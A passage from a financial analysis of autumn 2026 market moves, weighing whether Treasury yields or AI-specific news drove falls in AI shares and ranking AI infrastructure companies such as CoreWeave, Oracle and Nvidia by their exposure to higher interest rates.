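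Lower yields did not cause this recovery, because the ten-year yield rose from 4.91% to about 5% between 20 November and 1 December. Investors had probably become less worried about AI. Nvidia had also reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). EconoTimes suggests that if confidence in AI spending keeps returning, it could push yields up, so AI shares and yields might keep rising together.

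Few investors were sure the recovery would last. Warren Pies of 3Fourteen Research looked at 29 earlier falls since 1950 in which the S&P 500 had recovered half its loss. The index went on to a new high in 22 cases and a new low in seven. The new lows were most common when the Fed was raising interest rates, and investors almost unanimously expected it to raise them again on 9 December.

### The episodes compared

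For each episode, the fourth column of the table shows how much the change in the ten-year yield alone would have altered the value of the same example company.

| Period | Ten-year yield | Shares | Effect of yield alone | Likely type of shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | 4.79% → 4.96% | AI shares under pressure, S&P 500 little changed | −4% | Rates, on thin evidence |
| 14 September | 4.96% → 4.98% | Nvidia −3.4% | −0.4% | AI |
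| 14 September to 6 October | 4.98% → about 5.3% | Nasdaq +5% | −7% | Optimism about growth |
| 14 October | 5.22% → 5.19%, after passing 5.30% | CoreWeave −15.5%, Nasdaq −1.9% | +0.6% | Mixed |
| 15 October | 5.19% → 5.10% | Chipmakers fell | +2% | AI |
| 5 November | 4.90% → 4.84% | Chip index −12.3% | +1.3% | AI |
| 12 November | 4.99% → 5.11% | Nvidia −4.3%, chip index −0.5% | −2.5% | Mixed, mostly Nvidia |
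| 20 November | 5.05% → as low as 4.91% | Nvidia −14%, Nasdaq −5.3% | +3% | AI |
| 20 November to 1 December | 4.91% → about 5% | S&P 500 +7% from its low, led by AI | −2% | AI, in reverse |

The biggest falls in AI shares came on 5 and 20 November, when yields were also falling. Even if AI shares were twice as sensitive to yields as the example company, the last column would not change for either day. Rate shocks probably mattered more in September and on the morning of 14 October, but the falls then were smaller or the evidence is weaker.

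These are the most eventful days of the autumn, however, so they may give a distorted picture. A gradual rise in yields can lower share prices over many quiet days. The table also can't show how AI shares would have reacted to the same bad news if the ten-year yield had still been 4%. Plans to pause data-centre construction would have been unwelcome at any interest rate, but with a lower yield investors might have worried less about companies' debts. Something similar may have happened in 2000, when technology shares collapsed several weeks after yields had peaked.

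### Multiples and expected earnings

A share price can fall because of a lower forward P/E, lower expected earnings or both. The next table shows how much of the falls between 6 October and 20 November would be due to each, depending on how earnings forecasts changed.

| Change in expected earnings | Change in P/E if price fell 18% (Nasdaq) | Change in P/E if price fell 40% (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|
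| −10% | −9% | −33% |
| None | −18% | −40% |
| +5% | −22% | −43% |

The first row looks the least likely. According to The Straits Times, analysts in mid-October expected third-quarter earnings to be more than 30% higher than a year earlier, thanks mainly to the largest AI companies. A sudden 10% cut to the following year's forecasts would have been a sharp reversal. Lower multiples therefore probably account for most of the fall, and perhaps all of it.

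The ten-year yield fell during the weeks when AI shares dropped, which should have raised multiples slightly, so yields don't explain the drop. With yields at 5.3%, the example company has a discount rate of about 10.1% and is worth $101 billion. A fall in yields to 5% would raise its value to $108 billion. For its value to drop by 18% instead, to $83 billion, the equity risk premium would have to rise by about 1.3 percentage points, or expected growth after year six would have to fall from 4% to about 2.3%. Investors became much more cautious, much less hopeful about growth, or both to a lesser degree.

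The forward P/E is also a poor way to separate the effect of interest rates from that of profits, because it includes only one year of earnings. If regulators delay data centres planned for 2028, a supplier's expected profit for the next twelve months may not change. Its share price still falls today, and its P/E falls with it, because investors expect lower profits in later years. Investors seem to have been looking that far ahead. EconoTimes reports that on 1 December they were reluctant to pay more for projected earnings while they tried to judge how the spending boom would look by 2028.

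Nvidia is the clearest example. After its fall on 12 November, it traded at 12 times expected earnings, its lowest valuation since 2012, according to AsiaOne. That is close to the multiple for the company with no growth in the earlier table, so investors were valuing one of the world's fastest-growing companies as if its profit would stay level for ever. They may instead have expected growth followed by a steep decline, which would give a similar multiple. Either way, they doubted Nvidia's future profits. A rise of a few tenths of a point in the Treasury yield would not lower a growth company's multiple from a normal level to 12.

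Over the whole year, yields look more important. The S&P 500 was only about 1% higher on 20 November than at the start of January, while expected earnings had risen by more than 11% by early September. Unless analysts cut their forecasts after that, the index's forward P/E was at least 9% lower than in January. The rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the ten-year yield would be enough to explain that fall. For a company growing at 3% with an initial discount rate of 8%, it would lower the P/E by about 14%, from 17.0 to 14.7.

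The timing still doesn't fit neatly with yields as the cause, since the index was at a record when yields were highest. By the start of December the rebound had also reversed much of the drop in multiples, and lower yields hadn't contributed. On the same assumption about forecasts, the S&P 500's forward P/E may have been as little as 3% lower than in January, although the ten-year yield was back at 5%.

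## Which AI infrastructure companies are most exposed

Higher interest rates would hurt some AI infrastructure companies far more than others. If the interest rate on all of CoreWeave's debt rose by one percentage point, the extra interest would equal more than half of its operating profit, at the pace it earned in the third quarter of 2026. The same increase on all the bonds Amazon sold in 2026 would equal less than 1% of its operating profit. Nvidia borrows very little, though many of its customers borrow heavily.

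### Comparing the accounts

A share with a high P/E is usually sensitive to the discount rate, but the P/E doesn't show how much debt the company has. Lenders look first at debt divided by EBITDA, which is yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If a company owes four times its EBITDA, each percentage point added to the interest rate on all its debt takes up another 4% of EBITDA. Because EBITDA leaves out the cost of chips wearing out, the ratio makes neoclouds look safer than they are.

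Free cash flow shows whether a company can manage without new loans. If it is negative, the company must raise money at today's rates, even if its old debt is cheap.

The figures below are approximate. Those for Oracle, Applied Digital and Digital Realty date from late 2025, before most of the rise in yields.

| Company | Free cash flow | Debt ÷ EBITDA | Cost of new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$42.4bn in a year | About 1 | Roughly 6% |
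| Alphabet | −$9.1bn in a quarter | Below 1 | Roughly 6% |
| Oracle | −$13bn in a year | About 4 | Higher than other hyperscalers |
| CoreWeave | −$7.5bn in a quarter | 5 to 8 | 7–7.5% secured, about 15% unsecured |
| Applied Digital | Negative | Very high during construction | About 10% |
| Digital Realty | Close to zero | About 5 | About 4%, in euros |
| Nvidia | Strongly positive | Far below 1 | Rarely needs to borrow |

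### Amazon and Alphabet

Both companies now spend more on buildings and equipment than they generate in operating cash flow. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares that quarter, more than four times the $9.1 billion shortfall. But its 2026 plan implies capital expenditure of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stays near $42 billion, that quarter's shortfall will be $21–31 billion.

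Amazon's operating cash flow was $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Its capital expenditure in the third quarter alone was $75.9 billion, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported. Operating cash flow averaged about $42 billion a quarter over the year, so capital expenditure almost certainly exceeded operating cash flow in the third quarter too.

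Amazon and Alphabet have had no trouble finding lenders. Matt Brill, a bond manager at Invesco, puts Amazon's 2026 bond sales at about $99 billion and Alphabet's at about $80 billion, including foreign-currency bonds (Brill, 2026, *Who pays for the AI revolution?*). The average investment-grade company pays a little under 0.8 percentage points more than the Treasury to borrow, or about 5.8% when the ten-year Treasury yields 5%. An extra percentage point of interest on Amazon's $99 billion would cost about $1 billion a year, compared with an operating profit of $28.1 billion in the third quarter alone (Amazon, 2026).

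Higher yields therefore affect these companies' shareholders mainly through the multiple. Alphabet's shares closed at $283.82 on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). The company earned $2.67 a share in the third quarter, excluding losses on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026). The shares therefore traded at about 27 times annualized third-quarter earnings. In the earlier table of multiples, a company with a forward P/E of 25 lost a quarter of its value when the discount rate rose by one percentage point.

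Heavy spending may also make the shares more sensitive to interest rates than they used to be, because it moves free cash flow further into the future. Alphabet can't easily reverse this spending. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. That is more than six years of operating cash flow at the third-quarter pace.

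### Oracle

Oracle is also a hyperscaler, but it began the boom with much more debt relative to its earnings. At the end of November 2025 it owed about $108 billion, roughly four times its EBITDA. Its free cash flow over the previous year was about minus $13 billion, so it had to keep borrowing.

Brill cites Oracle's widening credit spread as an example of how bond investors respond when a company's financing needs worry them. In December 2025 the annual cost of five-year insurance against an Oracle default rose above 1.2% of the amount insured, its highest since 2009. Average investment-grade spreads have stayed low throughout the boom, so investors were worried about Oracle in particular.

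Oracle's borrowing costs could also rise suddenly. At the end of 2025, both S&P and Moody's rated its debt two steps above junk. Many funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, so they would have to sell Oracle's if it lost that rating. Amazon and Alphabet are rated much further above junk. Higher Treasury yields would add to the interest bill of an already stretched company, though they would not cause a downgrade by themselves.

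Oracle also depends heavily on one customer. It had $523 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of November 2025, and OpenAI accounted for more than half. If OpenAI struggled to raise money, Oracle would still owe what it had borrowed to build OpenAI's data centres.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% in the third quarter of 2026, to $3.66 billion, but its interest costs rose slightly faster, from $310 million to $846 million. Its operating profit was only $207 million and it lost $709 million overall, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September.

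By the company's own adjusted measure, its second-quarter EBITDA was $1.51 billion, or 59% of revenue (The Energy Mag, 2026). Annualized, that gives a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 7.8. If the margin stayed at 59% in the third quarter, EBITDA was about $2.2 billion, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 5.4.

CoreWeave makes a loss, so it has no P/E, and its P/S leaves out its debt, which is about 3.6 times its expected 2026 sales. At a P/S of 3, the business is therefore valued at more than 6 times sales, counting both shares and debt.

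Interest rates on CoreWeave's different debts vary widely. CoreWeave (2026) lists them in its filing for the first quarter.

| Debt at 31 March 2026 | Amount | Matures | Effective interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip loan 1.0 | $1.4bn | 2028 | 15% |
| Chip loan 2.0 | $4.4bn | 2030 | 11% |
| Chip loan 2.1 | $3.0bn | 2031 | 9% |
| Chip loan 3.0 | $1.7bn | 2030 | 9% |
| Chip loan 4.0 | $1.3bn | 2032 | 7% |
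| Unsecured bonds | $3.8bn | 2030–31 | 10% |
| Convertible bonds | $2.6bn | 2031 | 2% |
| Equipment and software finance | $5.0bn | 2026–30 | 10% |

Between 2023, when CoreWeave took out its first chip loan, and early 2026, the effective rate on these loans fell from 15% to 7%. The Fed cut its policy rate by less than two points over the same period, so lenders had evidently become more comfortable with the company and its customers. Convertible bonds look cheap because investors accept lower interest in return for the right to exchange the bonds for shares. Shareholders bear part of the cost, since they own a smaller portion of the company if that happens.

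CoreWeave's Loan 4.0 shows how Treasury yields affect a neocloud's borrowing costs. CoreWeave can borrow up to $8.5 billion under it, in stages, until June 2027. About $4.5 billion has a floating rate, 2.25 points above an overnight rate that follows the Fed's policy rate. The other $4 billion has a fixed rate, 2 points above the yield on comparable Treasuries on the day CoreWeave borrows. If that yield rises from 4% to 5% before CoreWeave borrows, the fixed rate rises from 6% to 7%. CoreWeave had borrowed only $1.3 billion by the end of March, so most of the loan was still exposed to later changes in interest rates.

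The loan agreement requires CoreWeave to hedge at least 95% of the floating-rate portion once the borrowing period is over, so increases in the policy rate after that should have little effect. Refinancing is probably the bigger worry. At the end of March, 47% of the company's $25.1 billion of debt was due by the end of 2027. CoreWeave may not have to refinance all of this, because it can repay the chip loans gradually from customers' payments, but its total debt has almost doubled since March.

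### The fall in CoreWeave's bonds

Two days of selling in mid-October pushed the yields on CoreWeave's bonds above 15%, Phillips and Peck reported. Most of the fall in price came from fear of default rather than higher Treasury yields. For example, a six-year bond paying 9.5% a year is worth 100 cents on the dollar when investors require a 9.5% yield. If Treasury yields rose by one point and the credit spread stayed the same, the price would fall to 96 cents. At a required yield of 15%, it would fall to 79 cents, close to where CoreWeave's bonds traded.

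But interest rates were part of that fear. John Atkins of the research company PitchBook told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked "speculative borrowing that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates". CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and act irrationally.

The fall made new unsecured bonds too expensive for CoreWeave. The company had raised more than $10 billion from unsecured and convertible debt in the second quarter. Dina reports that in November CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields.

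CoreWeave can still borrow against its customers' contracts. In November it was planning such a loan at 7–7.5%, about half the yield on its unsecured bonds. A similar loan in the spring cost around 6%, according to Fortune (2026). The year's rise in the ten-year Treasury yield could account for much of the increase. Its secured borrowing costs have roughly followed Treasury yields, while its unsecured costs have depended far more on whether investors think it will survive.

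Secured lenders are also taking more risk. The customer contracts behind CoreWeave's earlier chip loans lasted at least as long as the loans. CoreWeave has since closed a $2.6 billion loan designed to finance shorter contracts, so it may have to find new customers for the same chips before it has repaid the loan.

Customers also help fund CoreWeave. They paid it $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, more than its entire operating cash flow, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Advance payments normally count as operating cash flow, so the business would probably have used up cash without them. CoreWeave expects another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. A hyperscaler that borrows at 6% can sensibly pay early to help a supplier that would otherwise borrow at 15%. But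 a customer that is short of money may be unable to do so, and CoreWeave plans $37–39 billion of capital expenditure in 2026.

### Developers and landlords

A long lease is a lot like a bond. Suppose a tenant will pay $10 million next year, with the rent rising by 2.5% a year, for 15 years. The lease is worth $105.6 million at a discount rate of 7% and $98.8 million at 8%, a fall of 6%. A three-year lease on the same terms would lose less than 2%, and the landlord could charge the market rent when it ended. Long leases protect a landlord's income if demand weakens, but they stop the landlord from raising rents by more than the agreed amount when interest rates go up.

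How the landlord finances the building matters even more. If it owes $80 million at a floating rate, the rise in rates cuts the value of its stake in the 15-year lease from $25.6 million to $18.8 million, or by 26%. If it has fixed the rate at 7% for 15 years, with equal yearly payments, its stake loses only 8%, because the value of the debt falls too.

Applied Digital, a US developer, has this mismatch. In 2025 it signed leases with CoreWeave for a campus in North Dakota. The leases run for about 15 years and are worth roughly $11 billion in total. That November it sold $2.35 billion of secured notes to help pay for the campus. The notes pay 9.25% interest and sold for 97 cents on the dollar, a yield of about 10%. They mature in 2030, when Applied Digital will have to refinance whatever it still owes, with about ten years left on the leases. If the new interest rate were two percentage points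 higher, refinancing the full amount would add $47 million a year in interest, while CoreWeave's rent would not change.

Applied Digital also depends on the credit of its tenant at this campus, CoreWeave, whose own bonds yielded 15% in October. Brill adds that bond investors increasingly want faster repayment, stronger lease protections and completed buildings instead of construction sites. These demands make it harder for developers to finance new projects.

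Established data-center landlords have more time to adjust to higher rates. Digital Realty's debt was about five times its EBITDA in late 2025, a higher ratio than Oracle's, but most of it was fixed-rate and the average rate was below 3%. Replacing $1 billion of that debt at 5.5% would add about $25 million to annual interest, but the bonds will be replaced gradually over many years. Equinix can raise prices sooner because most of its thousands of customers have contracts lasting a few years.

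Share prices can change much faster than the interest bill, though, because many people own real estate investment trusts for their dividends. Suppose a trust pays $5 a share each year and its shares cost $125, a dividend yield of 4%. If safe bonds start to pay more and investors want a 5% yield from the trust, the share price falls to $100 unless they also expect faster dividend growth.

### Nvidia

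Nvidia is profitable enough to keep growing without borrowing. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Nvidia's multiple also makes it less exposed to rising rates than its growth would suggest. At its mid-November valuation of 12 times expected earnings, it would lose about 11% of its value if the discount rate rose by one percentage point, as would the no-growth company in the table of multiples. If investors expect Nvidia's profit to peak soon and then decline, more of its value comes from the next few years, so the loss would be even smaller.

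Its customers are a much bigger risk. A cloud company buys chips mostly to expand, so its orders can fall while its own business is still growing. Suppose it has 100 racks of chips and expands by 40%, buying 40 more. If it expands by only 20% the next year, it buys 28 (20% of 140), and its supplier's sales fall by 30%. This is probably part of why chip shares fell much further than hyperscalers' shares after the November elections. The same effect would apply if higher borrowing costs caused the slowdown.

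Nvidia's guarantees add to this exposure because it would have to pay when its customers were weakest and its own orders were probably falling. Its guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus equals about five months of profit at the latest pace. Nvidia could afford that, unless several guarantees came due in the same slump.

### How one company's exposure reaches another

Suppose an AI developer agrees to pay a cloud company $10 billion a year for computing power. The cloud company borrows to buy chips and rents a building for $2 billion a year. Interest rates then rise, investors put less money into the AI developer, and the developer can afford only $7 billion a year. The cloud company loses $3 billion a year in revenue but still owes its lenders and its landlord. It has already paid the chipmaker for the first chips, but it cancels its next order.

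The landlord loses nothing at first. If the cloud company is Amazon, it will almost certainly keep paying rent. If it is a neocloud that can't absorb the loss, the landlord's lenders may have to rely on a guarantee, which could pass the cost to the chipmaker. Higher rates can hurt any of these companies, even one with no floating-rate debt.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an important customer for AI infrastructure companies. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that a securities filing in early November disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so the commitments are about 13 times its yearly revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost roughly $90 billion a year,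 which is still more than that revenue.

Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so it may well earn enough to pay its suppliers. But it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so it still depends on investors. If higher discount rates led them to value its distant profits less, Anthropic would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. It might then sign fewer new contracts or ask suppliers to change existing ones.

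Amazon and Alphabet are exposed to Anthropic both as suppliers and as shareholders. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, according to Newsroom America. A year later, losses on Anthropic and SpaceX together lowered Alphabet's earnings from $2.67 a share to $2.12. A setback at Anthropic could reduce either company's reported profit well before it affected cloud sales.

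### The reply that contracts and growth protect the stronger companies

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has a backlog of $578 billion, a little over three years of revenue at its current pace. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the business's sales grew by 39% in the third quarter and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of about 40% in each of the next two years. That would take yearly revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. Growth on this scale would matter far more than higher rates making data centres a few percent more expensive. Google's cloud revenue doubled over the year, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

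The growth in hyperscalers' debt also looks less alarming next to their earnings. Brill calculates that their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion. He expects their combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. This forecast is not cautious, because it assumes that EBITDA grows by 30% a year, and Invesco may own these companies' bonds. But hyperscalers could fall well short of the forecast and still pay their lenders comfortably.

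Shareholders have less protection, because signed contracts make revenue more certain but not profit. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it reported its results, despite its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years, partly because investors were worried about how much cash it was using.

A large backlog can increase CoreWeave's exposure to interest rates. Its contracts were worth $132.5 billion at the end of September, about nine years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Relative to revenue, that is almost three times Amazon's backlog. But customers owe most of this money only if CoreWeave provides the computing power, and it must first borrow to build the capacity. If rates rise after it has agreed a price but before it has fixed the interest rate on its loans, the extra interest reduces its profit.

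CoreWeave's best defense against higher interest rates is its ability to charge new customers more. Its capacity was effectively sold out in August, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026). On that month's earnings call, the company said it expected contracts signed in the second quarter to have margins 5 to 10 percentage points higher than other recent contracts (CoreWeave, 2026). An extra percentage point of interest on all its debt would cost about 3% of revenue, so the higher margins would more than cover that increase on those contracts, but they would not cover the cost of borrowing at 15%.

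### A ranking

The ranking below assumes that Treasury yields rise and stay high, and that the economy does not grow any faster. It is a judgement based on the companies' accounts, not a formula.

| Rank | Company | Main channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CoreWeave | Borrowing costs | Interest is four times operating profit, and it must keep borrowing to fulfil its contracts |
| 2 | Applied Digital | Borrowing costs | Fixed rents, debt due long before the leases end, and a weak tenant |
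| 3 | Oracle | Borrowing costs | Heavy debt, negative free cash flow and reliance on OpenAI |
| 4 | Digital Realty | Multiple | Long leases and dividends that compete with bonds, though its debt costs rise slowly |
| 5 | Amazon and Alphabet | Multiple | High valuations and distant free cash flow, but little trouble paying interest |
| 6 | Nvidia | Customers | Low multiple and little need to borrow, but sales depend on customers who do |

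Nvidia is the hardest company to rank. It belongs at the bottom of the ranking if higher rates only reduce valuations, but if they also lead hyperscalers to slow their expansion, its profit could fall by more than Amazon's or Alphabet's, and it would rank above both. Evidence that companies adjust their required returns slowly suggests that hyperscalers would take years to slow their expansion, but neoclouds could cut their orders within months.

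The order also depends on whether Treasury yields or credit spreads are rising. A higher ten-year yield with steady credit spreads would hurt landlords and richly valued hyperscalers most, relative to their usual risks. Wider spreads would barely affect Amazon but could leave CoreWeave and Applied Digital unable to finish what they are building, even if Treasury yields fell. In October, CoreWeave was closer to the second case.
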